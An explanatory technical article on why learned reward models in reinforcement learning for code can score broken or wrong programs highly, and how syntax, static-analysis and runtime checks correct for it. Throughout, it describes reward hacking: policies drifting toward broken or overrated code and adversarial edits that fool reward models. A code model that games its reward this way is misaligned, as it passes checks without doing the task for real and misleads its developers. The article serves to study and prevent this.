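# Why learned reward models can score broken code highly, and how syntax and runtime checks correct for it

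## How code models are trained and scored in reinforcement learning

Developers first train a code-writing language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of prose and source code, then fine-tune it on worked examples so that it answers requests instead of just continuing them. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts programming problems, each attempt receives a score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained this way the policy.

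The score can come from running the program on tests or from a reward model, a second network that has learned from comparisons which answers are better and gives each new answer a single number. Because a reward model scores a program without running it, it can give a high number to broken code, meaning output that contains no usable program, or a program that crashes or does not parse or compile. Training on those numbers produces more broken code. The usual remedy is to add automatic checks that take little compute to the learned score. How well that works depends a good deal on how the training loop turns scores into updates.

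### One training step

A step starts with a prompt, the text of a programming problem. Take a very small one: write a Python function `total(n)` that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 4 the answer should be 10. The policy builds its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt gives different programs on different tries. Suppose that five tries give one correct program and four faulty ones. This is the correct one:

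```python
def total(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))
```

The `+ 1` is there because Python's `range` leaves out its end point.

Program A lacks a closing bracket:

```python
def total(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1)
```

Python cannot parse this code, so it stops with a syntax error before running any of it.

Program B parses, but its last line misspells a name:

```python
def total(n):
    result = 0
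    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        result += i
    return reslt
```

Nothing called `reslt` exists. The error appears only when Python reaches that line, so somebody has to call the function to find out.

Program C never finishes:

```python
def total(n):
    result = 0
    while n > 0:
        result += n
    return result
```

Nothing inside the loop makes n smaller, so for any positive n the loop goes on for ever.

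Program D runs to the end and returns the wrong number:

```python
def total(n):
    return sum(range(1, n))
```

For n = 4 it adds 1, 2 and 3 and returns 6.

Each of the five programs gets a score. The training algorithm compares the scores, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of higher-scoring programs more probable and those of lower-scoring programs less probable. The next step repeats this with new prompts and the slightly changed policy. The answers to one prompt form a group, and all the answers scored in one step form a batch.

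Real runs do the same thing on a larger scale. *CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters, for 250 steps by default, sampling eight programs per problem with a batch size of 128. Responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long because the policy writes out its reasoning as well as the program. A script therefore has to extract the code from the response before it can be scored.

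### Scores from running the program

A unit test runs a program on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a unit test might check that `total(4)` equals 10. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes the standard reward for code as 1 if the program's output matches the expected output on every test, and 0 otherwise.

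Nobody reviews the programs a model writes during training before they run, and some may delete files or use up all the memory. Developers therefore run them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short teaching example, in which a Python function writes the program and its tests to a temporary directory and runs the tests with a three-second limit. The function returns 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if a test fails or the time runs out. According to the code's comments, a production system also needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits and no network access. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a working setup in which a 14-billion-parameter model fixes real bugs from GitHub repositories. The model issues commands inside a container with no network connection, and the reward is 1 if the repository's test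 suite passes at the end.

With the single test above, programs A to D all score 0, for four different reasons. Some developers give partial credit instead. *ExecVerify* (2026) scores a program by the share of tests it passes. If a second test required `total(0)` to equal 0, program D would score 0.5, because it happens to be right for n = 0.

### From scores to an update

A raw score of 1 or 0.5 does not tell the algorithm which way to push. It needs a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets one from an extra network that predicts how much reward to expect, and this network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of the group as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

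A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. For the five programs scored by the test, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each faulty one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

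Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The update therefore lowers the probability of every token in program A, including those in the correct parts, because the score doesn't indicate where the fault is. GRPO also limits how much each update changes the probabilities. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

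Two properties of the formula matter a lot for broken code. First, it depends only on how an answer's score compares with the others in its group, so adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes nothing. Second, the policy learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. Had it produced only programs A to D, all four would have scored zero on the test, every score would have equalled the mean, and the group would not have changed the policy.

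Most setups also add a penalty based on how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' token probabilities, multiplied by a coefficient, β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.005, and *ExecVerify*, which scores by tests, set it to zero. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some recent work drops the penalty, but found that keeping it helps to stabilise training when the scores come from a reward model.

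### When there are no tests

Most developers use tests to score code where good tests exist. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers. They recommend execution as the main reward for code generation whenever compiler or test feedback is available, and learned preferences for secondary goals. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open-weight coding model, argues more broadly that most coding tasks suit training by execution, not only the contest problems that earlier work relied on.

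Unit tests are hard to get because each one needs a known expected output. Contest problems come with official solutions, but such problems are few. Zhu and colleagues count 13,000 in one well-known collection and 25,000 training problems in another. Language models can generate hundreds of thousands of new problems, but these have no official solutions. The Qwen developers therefore generate candidate tests too, and keep the ones on which independently written solutions agree most. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) calls such methods circular and cites work finding that the resulting tests are often brittle or wrong.

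A lot of code also can't run by itself because it calls a database, a company's internal library, or many other files in the same project. Paul and colleagues argue that self-contained code is very rare in practice, so a policy that learns only from executable problems is trained on an unrepresentative sample of programming. They add that this restriction rules out most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at a time. Masud and colleagues note a similar problem in code completion, where the output to be scored is often a fragment rather than a program.

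Input–output tests don't measure some qualities of code, such as readability. Paul and colleagues also train their reward models to score security and the use of time and memory. Web pages are perhaps the clearest case. Because front-end code lacks traditional unit tests, *ReLook* (2025) uses a model that can process images to score the rendered page. In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to whole websites. They give a vision-language model screenshots and the user's request, and it returns a score from 0 to 5 for layout, colour and general fit.

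Scoring speed also matters. When Zhu and colleagues used scores to pick the best of eight candidate programs, their reward model took 0.31 seconds per problem, while a method that generates and runs tests took 3.20 seconds. Generating the tests took about two thirds of that time.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an alternative to the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. Its training pipeline uses test cases or simple rules for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and judges answers with the help of rubrics. Conventional reward models are still used for code, though, and the problem of broken code is most severe with them.

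### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model typically starts as an ordinary language model. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. They then train the network on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled "better".

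The labels can come from people or, for code, from tests. Zhu and colleagues took programs that an earlier policy had written for 24,000 problems with verified tests, and counted a program as good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any. This produced 52,574 pairs. The tests are used only to train the reward model, which can then score programs for problems that have no tests. The team then trained a policy on 20,000 additional problems without tests.

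The training objective rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write q for the problem, c+ for the better program, c− for the worse one and r for the reward model's score. The probability that c+ beats c− is then

P = sigmoid(r(q, c+) − r(q, c−))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

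−log sigmoid(r(q, c+) − r(q, c−))

Say the better program scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the difference is −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the better program's score relative to the worse one's.

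The loss depends only on the difference between two programs' scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so the scale has no natural zero, and a positive score does not mean that a program is good. In one of Zhu and colleagues' training runs, correct programs had a mean learned score of 10.94 and incorrect ones a mean of 3.77. Choosing a score low enough to penalize a program therefore requires knowing roughly what other programs score.

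GRPO works well with scores that have no fixed scale because it uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* presents this as an advantage of GRPO, since reward models are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. A learned reward model also gives different scores to programs that a pass-or-fail test scores the same. Zhu and colleagues attribute their reward model's gains over test-based training to this finer signal.

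But finer distinctions help only if better programs get higher scores. Suppose a reward model gives the correct version of `total` a score of 6, program A a 5, program D a 4, program B a 3 and program C a 2. These scores are invented but plausible, since program A is one character away from being correct. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. Program A, which Python cannot even parse, gets an advantage of (5 − 4)/1.41, or about +0.71, compared with −0.5 under the unit test. The update will therefore make the model more likely to omit the bracket.

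## Why a learned reward model can rate broken code highly

Zhu and colleagues warn that a reward model may give "unpredictably high scores to seemingly plausible but syntactically broken code". Training on unit tests avoids this problem because a broken program fails as soon as the sandbox runs it. The warning is worth taking seriously partly because of how a reward model learns to score, and partly because of how reinforcement learning responds to the model's mistakes.

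### The network processes code as text

A Python parser checks a program against fixed rules and rejects it if any rule is broken. A reward model does not apply such rules. Program A, the version of `total` with a missing bracket, differs from the correct version by a single character, which is enough for the parser to reject it. The reward model receives almost the same input for both versions, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will score them very differently.

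A reward model may still be able to detect a missing bracket. Language models learn from enormous amounts of code, nearly all of it with matching brackets, and a large network can learn from these examples to count them. But it may do so unreliably in a long program with deep nesting. Program B's misspelled name is probably harder to catch, because the network has to connect the last line with definitions further up. In real software, whether a line crashes can also depend on the installed version of a library, which the program's text often doesn't show.

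*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) gives some idea of how similar a neural network's representations of correct and incorrect programs can be. The study assembled lists of two to five attempts at the same contest problem, with exactly one fully correct attempt in each list, and used a separate network to turn every program into a vector. The average cosine similarity between vectors in a list was about 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In the hardest lists, where even the wrong programs passed at least 70% of the tests, it was 0.93. Because these were independent attempts, a program and a copy with one bracket missing would presumably be even more similar.

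A reward model that can't run the code has to rely partly on features that tend to accompany good code. Zhu and colleagues looked for these features in the mistakes made by their reward model, CodeScaler. In 347 groups, the highest-scoring program failed its tests. These programs were 28% longer than top-scoring programs that passed, contained 37% more algorithmic keywords, and came after reasoning that was 38% longer. In 166 groups, a correct program scored lowest, and these correct responses were half as long as incorrect responses that scored lowest in their groups. One problem asked for the number of swaps needed to move all black balls to the right. A correct 278-character solution scored 3.97, while a 661-character solution that moved them to the left scored 7.53.

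That second program runs, and the other figures cover every kind of failed test, so none of this measures broken code directly. But deleting a bracket barely shortens a program and leaves its keywords in place, so a broken program would keep most of the score it gets for its length and keywords.

Comments in the code can also bias a network. Venkatkrishna and colleagues asked language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to pick the better of two programs, then altered one program and recorded how the verdicts changed. When a comment described the correct program as incorrect, 76% of the changed verdicts went to the wrong program. When a comment presented the wrong program as the contest's reference solution, 73% did. Obscuring the variable names or compressing the code had much less effect, at 56% and 51%, where 50% would mean no bias. These models write out a verdict instead of producing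 a score, but conventional reward models are built on the same kind of network.

### Nothing puts broken code at the bottom of the scale

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, and GRPO handles this by comparing only answers to the same prompt. But GRPO keeps the reward model's ranking of those answers, and the reward model's training loss does not determine much of that ranking.

Each comparison that Zhu and colleagues built pairs a correct program with an incorrect one, so none compares a program that doesn't parse with one that runs and returns the wrong number. The loss trains the model to score both kinds of incorrect program below correct ones, but not to score the program that doesn't parse below the one that runs.

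The push also fades quickly as the correct answer's lead grows. Its strength is 1 − P, where P is the reward model's probability that the correct answer wins. When the scores are equal, P and the push are both 0.5. With a 5-point lead, P is 0.993 and the push is about 0.007, roughly 75 times weaker. For example, a correct program might score 10.9 and a wrong program that still runs might score 3.8, which are roughly CodeScaler's averages for correct and wrong programs. A broken program could score 5.9, and further training would barely lower its score because it is already 5 points below the correct program. It would still score 2.1 points above the wrong program that runs.

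How much harm this does depends on the other answers in the group. If several of the eight answers are correct, the broken program probably scores below the average and becomes less likely. If the problem is hard and all eight answers are wrong, the broken program can score above the average and become more likely. For example, if seven wrong programs score 3.8 and the broken one scores 5.9, the broken one gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Under unit tests all eight would score 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Learned scores are attractive because they give a finer signal, but since they are almost never exactly equal, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets reinforced even when all eight fail.

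Zhu and colleagues make the point more briefly: the raw output of a Bradley–Terry model "does not guarantee a global minimum for invalid inputs".

Paul and colleagues trained separate reward models for correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, then merged the five into one. The merged model picked the better program 77.1% of the time, compared with 87.9% for a single model trained on all five kinds of program pairs together. They attribute the gap to the Bradley–Terry loss allowing each model to learn a different scale.

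They also add a term to the loss that penalises the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls the better program's score above zero and the worse one's below it. The term's weight has to stay small because larger weights made the reward model less accurate. The term usefully centres the scores around zero, but broken programs and wrong ones both score below zero, in no particular order.

### Broken programs may be rare in the training pairs

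To learn to rank broken code below correct code, a reward model needs enough broken code in its training pairs. Zhu and colleagues took their pairs from a policy that was training on unit tests, and discarded its output from the first 100 of 250 steps. Broken code is most common early in training. When the team later trained policies on CodeScaler's scores, 30–37% of answers were invalid in the early phase. By step 250, the share had dropped to about 7% for the policy with 8 billion parameters and 1.3% for the one with 14 billion. The pairs came from a different run, but that run used the same 8-billion-parameter base model and the same problems, so discarding the first 100 steps probably removed much of the broken code. The team doesn't report how many broken programs the 52,574 pairs contain.

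The collection that Paul and colleagues built is much larger, with more than 350,000 pairs. For 54,969 of them, they told a language model to insert functional, logical and algorithmic bugs into a working solution while keeping the code looking much the same. They allowed small syntax errors but didn't require them, so the share of these programs that fail to parse could be anywhere from tiny to substantial. The largest source, with 126,586 pairs, consists of GitHub files before and after a change that developers accepted. The earlier version is usually working software that somebody improved, so a reward model learns little from these pairs about code that doesn't parse.

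Zhu and colleagues tested how much training examples matter for another failure, a program that solves a different problem from the one in the prompt. They trained three versions of CodeScaler. The first was trained without pairs containing such programs and gave them an average score of −6.87. Adding these pairs to about 30% of the data lowered the average to −14.85, and adding them to 50% lowered it to −17.45. On a held-out test set, the chance that a good program outscored a bad one rose from 91.1% to 99.0% at 30% and didn't improve further at 50%.

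Examples help a lot, but reward models also generalise to some failures that they have never seen. The first version was trained without any of these example pairs and still scored irrelevant programs far below correct ones. Broken code is probably a harder case, because a program with a missing bracket looks just like a good one, while a solution to a different problem has a different structure and different variable names.

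People or language models choosing between two answers without test results may also label one "better" when both are broken. The loss then raises that program's score relative to the other's, and over many such pairs the reward model learns which broken programs look best. Pairs like those of Zhu and colleagues avoid this because they never contain two failing programs.

### Training turns rare errors into common ones

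A reward model that makes a few mistakes can still be useful for picking the best of several finished programs. The same mistakes do more harm in reinforcement learning because the policy changes in response to the scores. If a certain kind of broken program scores well, the policy writes more programs of that kind, and they make up a larger share of what the reward model scores.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of a policy's programs are valid and score 6, 28% are broken and score 2, and the remaining 2% are broken in a way that the reward model overrates and score 9. The reward model looks good, because given a random valid program and a random broken one, it prefers the valid one in 28 out of 30 cases, or 93%.

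Suppose the policy writes eight programs for each problem, and is then retrained until its output matches the highest-scoring ones. An overrated program gets the highest score whenever the eight include at least one. If 2% of the policy's programs are overrated, the probability of this is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. After retraining, about 15% of its programs are overrated, so the probability in the next round is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73%.

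| Round | Valid (score 6) | Broken (score 2) | Broken, overrated (score 9) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 28% | 2% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 85% | almost 0% | 15% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 8.2 |
| 3 | almost 0% | 0% | almost 100% | 9.0 |

The first round halves the share of broken code, from 30% to 15%, and raises the average score. But the reward model overrates nearly all the broken code that remains, so it now gets almost every comparison between valid and broken code wrong, even though it hasn't changed. The average score keeps rising until the policy writes only broken programs.

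GRPO moves in the same direction as this but much more slowly, and the KL penalty limits it further. A group with one broken program overrated at 9 and seven valid ones at 6 again gives advantages of +2.65 and −0.38. They would be the same if the broken program scored 6.1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

In the long run, the result depends on whether broken code outscores the good programs that the policy actually writes. If the broken program scores slightly less than the valid ones, training can correct the error, provided that the policy writes enough correct programs. In the earlier example, program A scored 5 against 6 for the correct version of `total`, and its advantage was positive only because weaker programs pulled the average down. As training makes those weaker programs rarer, the average rises above 5 and program A's advantage turns negative. If the bracket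 error doesn't affect the score and both versions get a 6, the scores never favour the correct version over program A. If the broken version scores higher, it can come to dominate the policy's output, as in the table.

The policy also has to be able to repeat the error. It can't learn anything lasting from a score that is too high by chance, because the error won't recur. But if the reward model consistently overrates long programs full of algorithmic keywords, the policy can learn to write them.

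Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how often a search can find errors of this kind, though in general text rather than code. They used an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters and 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones that the model initially scored lower. A search program made small edits to the worse answers, such as inserting, deleting or swapping characters and words. It kept the highest-scoring variants and repeated the process for up to 512 rounds. In 93.3% of cases, the edited answer scored higher than the good one.

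The same authors describe a policy in training as an adversary of the reward model, but their search is far more aggressive than a policy. The search scored up to 256 variants of an answer per round, for about 98 rounds on average, whereas a policy typically gets a handful of tries per problem and draws them from what it already tends to write. Still, the result shows that a reward model can rank every original answer correctly and yet give high scores to bad answers close to them.

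Training the reward model on manipulated text helped somewhat, lowering the search's success rate to 62.7%. Tamber and colleagues then used an ordinary and a hardened reward model to train policies with 8 billion parameters, and had a language model compare the policies' answers. In one setting, the policy trained with the hardened reward model won 46% of the comparisons and lost 40%.

Some evidence also suggests that a reward model's errors don't always dominate training. Zhu and colleagues extended one CodeScaler run from 250 to 650 steps and checked it every 50 steps. The learned score and the share of programs that passed the tests rose together throughout. However, that run used a syntax filter, so unparseable programs never received a learned score.

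### What the measurements say about broken code

Most published measurements compare correct programs with incorrect ones, regardless of why the incorrect ones failed. Zhu and colleagues drew random pairs of one correct and one incorrect program from their training records, and CodeScaler scored the correct program higher 87.9% of the time. The average scores of the two classes were 1.71 standard deviations apart. If the scores in each class followed a bell curve, about 4% of incorrect programs would score higher than the average correct one. The top-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. CodeScaler was trained on pairs from the same base model and set of problems, so it would probably do worse elsewhere.

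Accuracy figures like CodeScaler's 87.9% are compatible with almost any treatment of broken code. If a tenth of the incorrect programs were broken, CodeScaler could rank every one of them above every correct program and still reach 87.9%, as long as it got 97.7% of the other comparisons right. It could also reach 87.9% by ranking every broken program last and making all its mistakes on programs that run.

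Training outcomes are a more practical test. Zhu and colleagues trained policies on two ready-made reward models: SkyworkRM, a general-purpose one, and AceCodeRM, which is specialised in code. They evaluated the policies on four sets of programming problems, with eight attempts per problem. The base model with 8 billion parameters solved 24.96% on average. Training on SkyworkRM raised this to 29.33% and training on AceCodeRM to 33.19%, while unit tests brought it to 37.01%. With 14 billion parameters the order was the same but the gaps were smaller: 35.08%, 38.17% and 39.12%, from a base of 31.79%. (An earlier passage in the same paper gives different averages for the smaller policies without explaining why, again in the same order.)

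The team then trained the smaller policy on 44,000 problems, 20,000 of them synthetic. The SkyworkRM run collapsed, with responses becoming extremely long and scores dropping rapidly. The best version from before the collapse averaged 30.98%. The AceCodeRM run didn't collapse but got steadily worse, and its reported average was 32.43%.

Broken code probably explains part of SkyworkRM's shortfall, since some of it disappeared when the team added a syntax filter and a minimum reward for invalid code. It explains the collapse less well. If the policy had learned to produce broken programs that the reward model overrated, its scores should have risen, as in the table above, but they fell. The responses may instead have grown until they hit the length limit before the program was finished, which would make much of the broken code a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Zhu and colleagues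 don't report how much of the output in these runs was broken.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the differences between the reward models either. Paul and colleagues tested more than 45 of them on a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. On the pairs about correctness, SkyworkRM did better than AceCodeRM and almost exactly as well as CodeScaler, a version of SkyworkRM trained further on code. SkyworkRM was also far better than AceCodeRM at finding correct solutions among 40 candidates, yet it produced the weakest policy.

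Paul and colleagues found a different order when they tested robustness on the pairs that Venkatkrishna and colleagues had altered to mislead a judge. A random guess is right half the time.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on misleading pairs, Python | Average of the trained 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM | 87.25% | 57.65% | 29.33% |
| AceCodeRM | 82.48% | 63.02% | 33.19% |
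| CodeScaler | 87.42% | 75.43% | 38.56% (with syntax filter) |

The last two columns rank the reward models in the same order. This fits the idea that training exposes a reward model's weak spots, which an average over ordinary programs can easily miss. But two rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six, and a filter helped CodeScaler. The largest model that Paul and colleagues trained, with 32 billion parameters, did best on the misleading pairs, scoring 81–83% depending on the language.

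The twelve alterations that Venkatkrishna and colleagues considered for these pairs add claims about who wrote a program or whether it is correct, insert misleading comments, or change the program's names and layout. None is meant to break the code, so a reward model could do well on all of them and still overlook a missing bracket.

The most useful figure would be how often a broken program outscores a valid one for the same problem. Zhu and colleagues don't report it, and the benchmark of Paul and colleagues sorts results by quality criterion, language and dataset, which doesn't isolate broken code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) comes closest to measuring this directly. It examines a judge that approves or rejects each answer, and counts how many approvals disappear when the code must also pass Python's syntax check. The approval rate fell by only 0.19 percentage points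 for a base model, but by 37.40 and 40.51 points for two trained models, so around four in ten of the trained models' answers had the judge's approval but weren't valid Python. None of the study's 70,239 invalid answers passed the execution tests.

Invalid answers made up no more than about 1% of the healthy base model's output but at least half of the two damaged trained models' output, so a judge's willingness to approve invalid code hardly affected the first result and dominated the other two. An evaluation on the base model alone would have missed the problem. However, a yes-or-no approval differs from a reward model's score, and the syntax check reveals the damage but not its cause. The 40 points therefore show how much credit a scorer can give broken code when it doesn't run it, but not how often a particular reward model will make the same mistake.

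## What syntax and runtime checks establish about a program

A parser can quickly determine whether a program is syntactically valid Python, which a reward model can only estimate. Other automatic checks show whether a program compiles or whether it crashes. Each check establishes something narrow, though, and a program that runs without crashing can still produce the wrong output.

The checks form a sequence because code has to parse before it can compile and compile before it can run. The table shows which of the four faulty versions of `total` each check catches, assuming every version is in a proper code block and the runtime check calls the function with n = 4.

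| Check | What passing establishes | What it needs | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The response contains text marked as code | A text search | None |
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | A parser | A |
| Compiling, in Python | The code also obeys some rules about where statements and names may appear | Python's compiler | A |
| Static analysis | The analyser found none of the faults it looks for | An analyser such as Pylint | A, B |
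| Loading | The imports work and the file's top-level statements run | A sandbox with the right libraries | A |
| Running to the end | The program didn't crash on this input and finished in time | A sandbox and an input | A, B, C |
| Producing output | The program printed or returned something | The same | A, B, C |

Program D passes everything, because none of these checks involves the right answer.

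### Checks that don't run the code

The first step is to extract the program from the policy's response. In *Agnostics*, a training system for many programming languages, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tell the policy to put its program in a Markdown block, which most chat models do anyway. A script then searches for the markers around the block. The search fails if, for example, the policy hit the length limit while it was still reasoning. A successful search establishes very little, since the block might not contain code.

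A parser then turns the text into a tree, in which the function definition contains a return statement, the return statement contains a call, and so on. It can't build a tree for Program A because a bracket is never closed. Parsing is fast and doesn't run the program, so the program can't delete files during this check.

In Python, parsing and compiling are separate steps. According to Python's documentation, one function builds a syntax tree and another compiles it into a code object. *Improve the docs of ast.parse regarding differences with compile()*, a change to that documentation, warns that code which parses may still not be valid. For example, `return 42` parses but doesn't compile on its own, because a return statement has to be inside a function. The same page notes that a large or complex enough input can crash the interpreter, so it is sensible to run even the parser in a separate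 process.

Neither step catches program B's misspelled `reslt`, because another part of the program might have created a global variable of that name by the time Python reaches the line. Python doesn't check types in advance either. The expression `"total: " + n` compiles, and fails only when it runs with a number as `n`. A Go or Rust compiler has to resolve names and types in advance, so it would reject both mistakes. Compiling successfully therefore rules out many more errors in a Rust program than in a Python one, but programs C and D would compile in Rust too.

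Published failure counts roughly fit this. In *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a model with 32 billion parameters wrote programs for 306 test tasks, about nine tenths of them in compiled languages. Before training, 266 of the programs failed to compile and 6 failed when run. The paper also gives a combined count of 225 compile and run failures, and doesn't explain the difference. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, written for a 2027 conference) trained mainly on Python. Before training, 8.0% of its model's programs had syntax errors and 9.7% crashed. The models and tasks are very different, so only the contrast in proportions is informative.

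Static analysis checks a program for known kinds of fault without running it, and can catch some that Python's compiler misses. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used Pylint, which reports undefined names and so would catch program B. Scoring with Pylint instead of unit tests cut the time per rollout (generating and scoring an answer) from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds.

However, Pylint's overall score is a poor test for broken code because it also reflects unused variables and coding style. A tidy program that crashes could outscore a messy one that works. A developer who wants to catch only broken code can look at the reported errors and ignore the rest. No such tool can catch every endless loop like Program C's. An analyser can recognise some, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

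### Checks that run the code

Loading a Python file executes its top-level statements. A top-level `def` statement creates a function without executing its body, so program B loads without an error. Even a function whose body contained only undefined names would load. A runtime check that only loads the file therefore tests little beyond its imports.

To learn more, the harness (the script that runs programs and records what happens) has to call the function with an argument, or supply text if the program reads its input that way. Inputs alone are much easier to get than unit tests, but they still need to be chosen with some care. With n = 0, for example, program C's loop never starts, and the function correctly returns 0. Program B fails for every whole number n, because it always reaches its last line, where the failure occurs.

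Running the program tests only the lines that it reaches. Consider this version of `total`:

```python
def total(n):
    if n < 0:
        raise ValeuError("n must not be negative")
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))
```

The program works for n = 4 and every other n that the problem allows. The misspelled `ValeuError` matters only if somebody passes a negative number, but Pylint would find it immediately. An analyser checks every line for only certain kinds of fault, so it complements execution, which reveals any kind of crash on the one path that runs.

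A program can also run to the end without doing anything useful. Sijwali and Saha (*SecureCodeRL*, 2026) tested models on contest problems in which the program has to print its answer. About a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, often because they computed a result but never printed it. About 60% printed the wrong output, and only about 5% crashed. Checking for output catches the programs that print nothing. For a function like `total`, the equivalent check is that it returns a value.

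Running programs takes more computing resources than parsing them. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that one training run may test 150,000 programs, each on several inputs. Starting a fresh container took about a hundred times as long as reusing one, so they keep a pool of containers running. They limit memory and processor use, and they kill any program that prints more than 5 megabytes, because a runaway program can print tens of gigabytes within 30 seconds. Compiling also needs a time limit, since some Julia programs contain macros that expand without end. Only a time limit stops program C, but a correct program that runs too slowly produces the same timeout.

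### When a correct program fails

The checks can also reject good code. Suppose a correct program imports NumPy, a common numerical library, and the sandbox doesn't have it. Python raises an error and the program fails the runtime check. If this happens throughout training, the policy learns to avoid NumPy.

When a program fails to import a library, the error message doesn't show whether the program or the sandbox is at fault, because Python raises the same error for a real library that isn't installed and one that the policy has made up. One way to tell is to list the permitted libraries in the prompt, as Jing and colleagues do. A program that then uses an unavailable library is at fault. Another is to run a known correct solution in the same sandbox. If that fails too, the sandbox is probably at fault.

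*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) flags errors in the execution environment separately in some of its reward schemes. It is probably best to leave a flagged answer out of its group, because any score would push the policy in some direction without evidence about the program.

Fragments cause a different kind of false alarm. A developer may ask for a few lines to paste into an existing file, and the right answer may be an `elif` branch or a bare return statement, neither of which compiles alone. The check should insert the fragment where it belongs in the file and then test the whole file. But the same fragment can be a real failure if the prompt asked for a complete file. Some of the trained model's remaining failures in Jing and colleagues' study were bare function bodies given in response to such a prompt.

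A correct answer may also come in two code blocks, say with `import math` in the first and a function that uses it in the second. A script that keeps only the last block gets a function that crashes, and one that keeps only the first gets no function. Joining the blocks fixes this answer but breaks another in which the second block shows sample output. No extraction rule handles every case correctly, so the prompt should state the one in use. It also seems harsh to penalize a formatting error as heavily as a program that can't run. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* subtracts only 0.1 when the harness can repair the formatting, so an otherwise perfect program scores 0.9.

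Version differences do similar damage. For instance, a parser for Python 3.9 rejects the `match` statement, which arrived in 3.10.

### Giving credit for getting part of the way

The simplest way to use these checks is all or nothing, where a program that fails any of them counts as broken. The alternative is a graded score that rises as a program gets further through the checks. *CodeRL* (2022) set out an early graded scale, and Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) reused its four values in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. More recent scales differ mainly in the scores they assign to failures.

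| How far the program gets | *CodeRL* | Sijwali and Saha | Jing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program to extract | not listed | 0 | −0.05 |
| Doesn't parse or compile | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Prints a wrong answer | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Passes all tests | +1 | 1 | 0.15 to 1.26 |

Sijwali and Saha add as much as 0.4 to a program's score for the share of tests it passes. The full score makes up 60% of the reward, and a security check supplies the rest. In Jing and colleagues' scale, a correct program's score depends on its speed.

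The values are largely guesses. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, object that finding good ones takes many trials. They instead rank the signals, with the share of tests passed first, then the type of error, then similarity to a reference solution. They compare two programs on the first signal and use the next only when the difference is too small. They then train a reward model on the results of these comparisons. On a set of 5,000 problems, their policy solved 1.72% at the first attempt, against 1.71% for *CodeRL*'s method. With 50 attempts, the figures were 10.19% and 9.81%. So the hand-picked values were not much worse, at least with the small models of the time.

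Another complaint is that the reward levels are too coarse. *CodeRL* points out that one stray space can stop a Python program from compiling. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* that such a program gets the same −1 as one with many errors.

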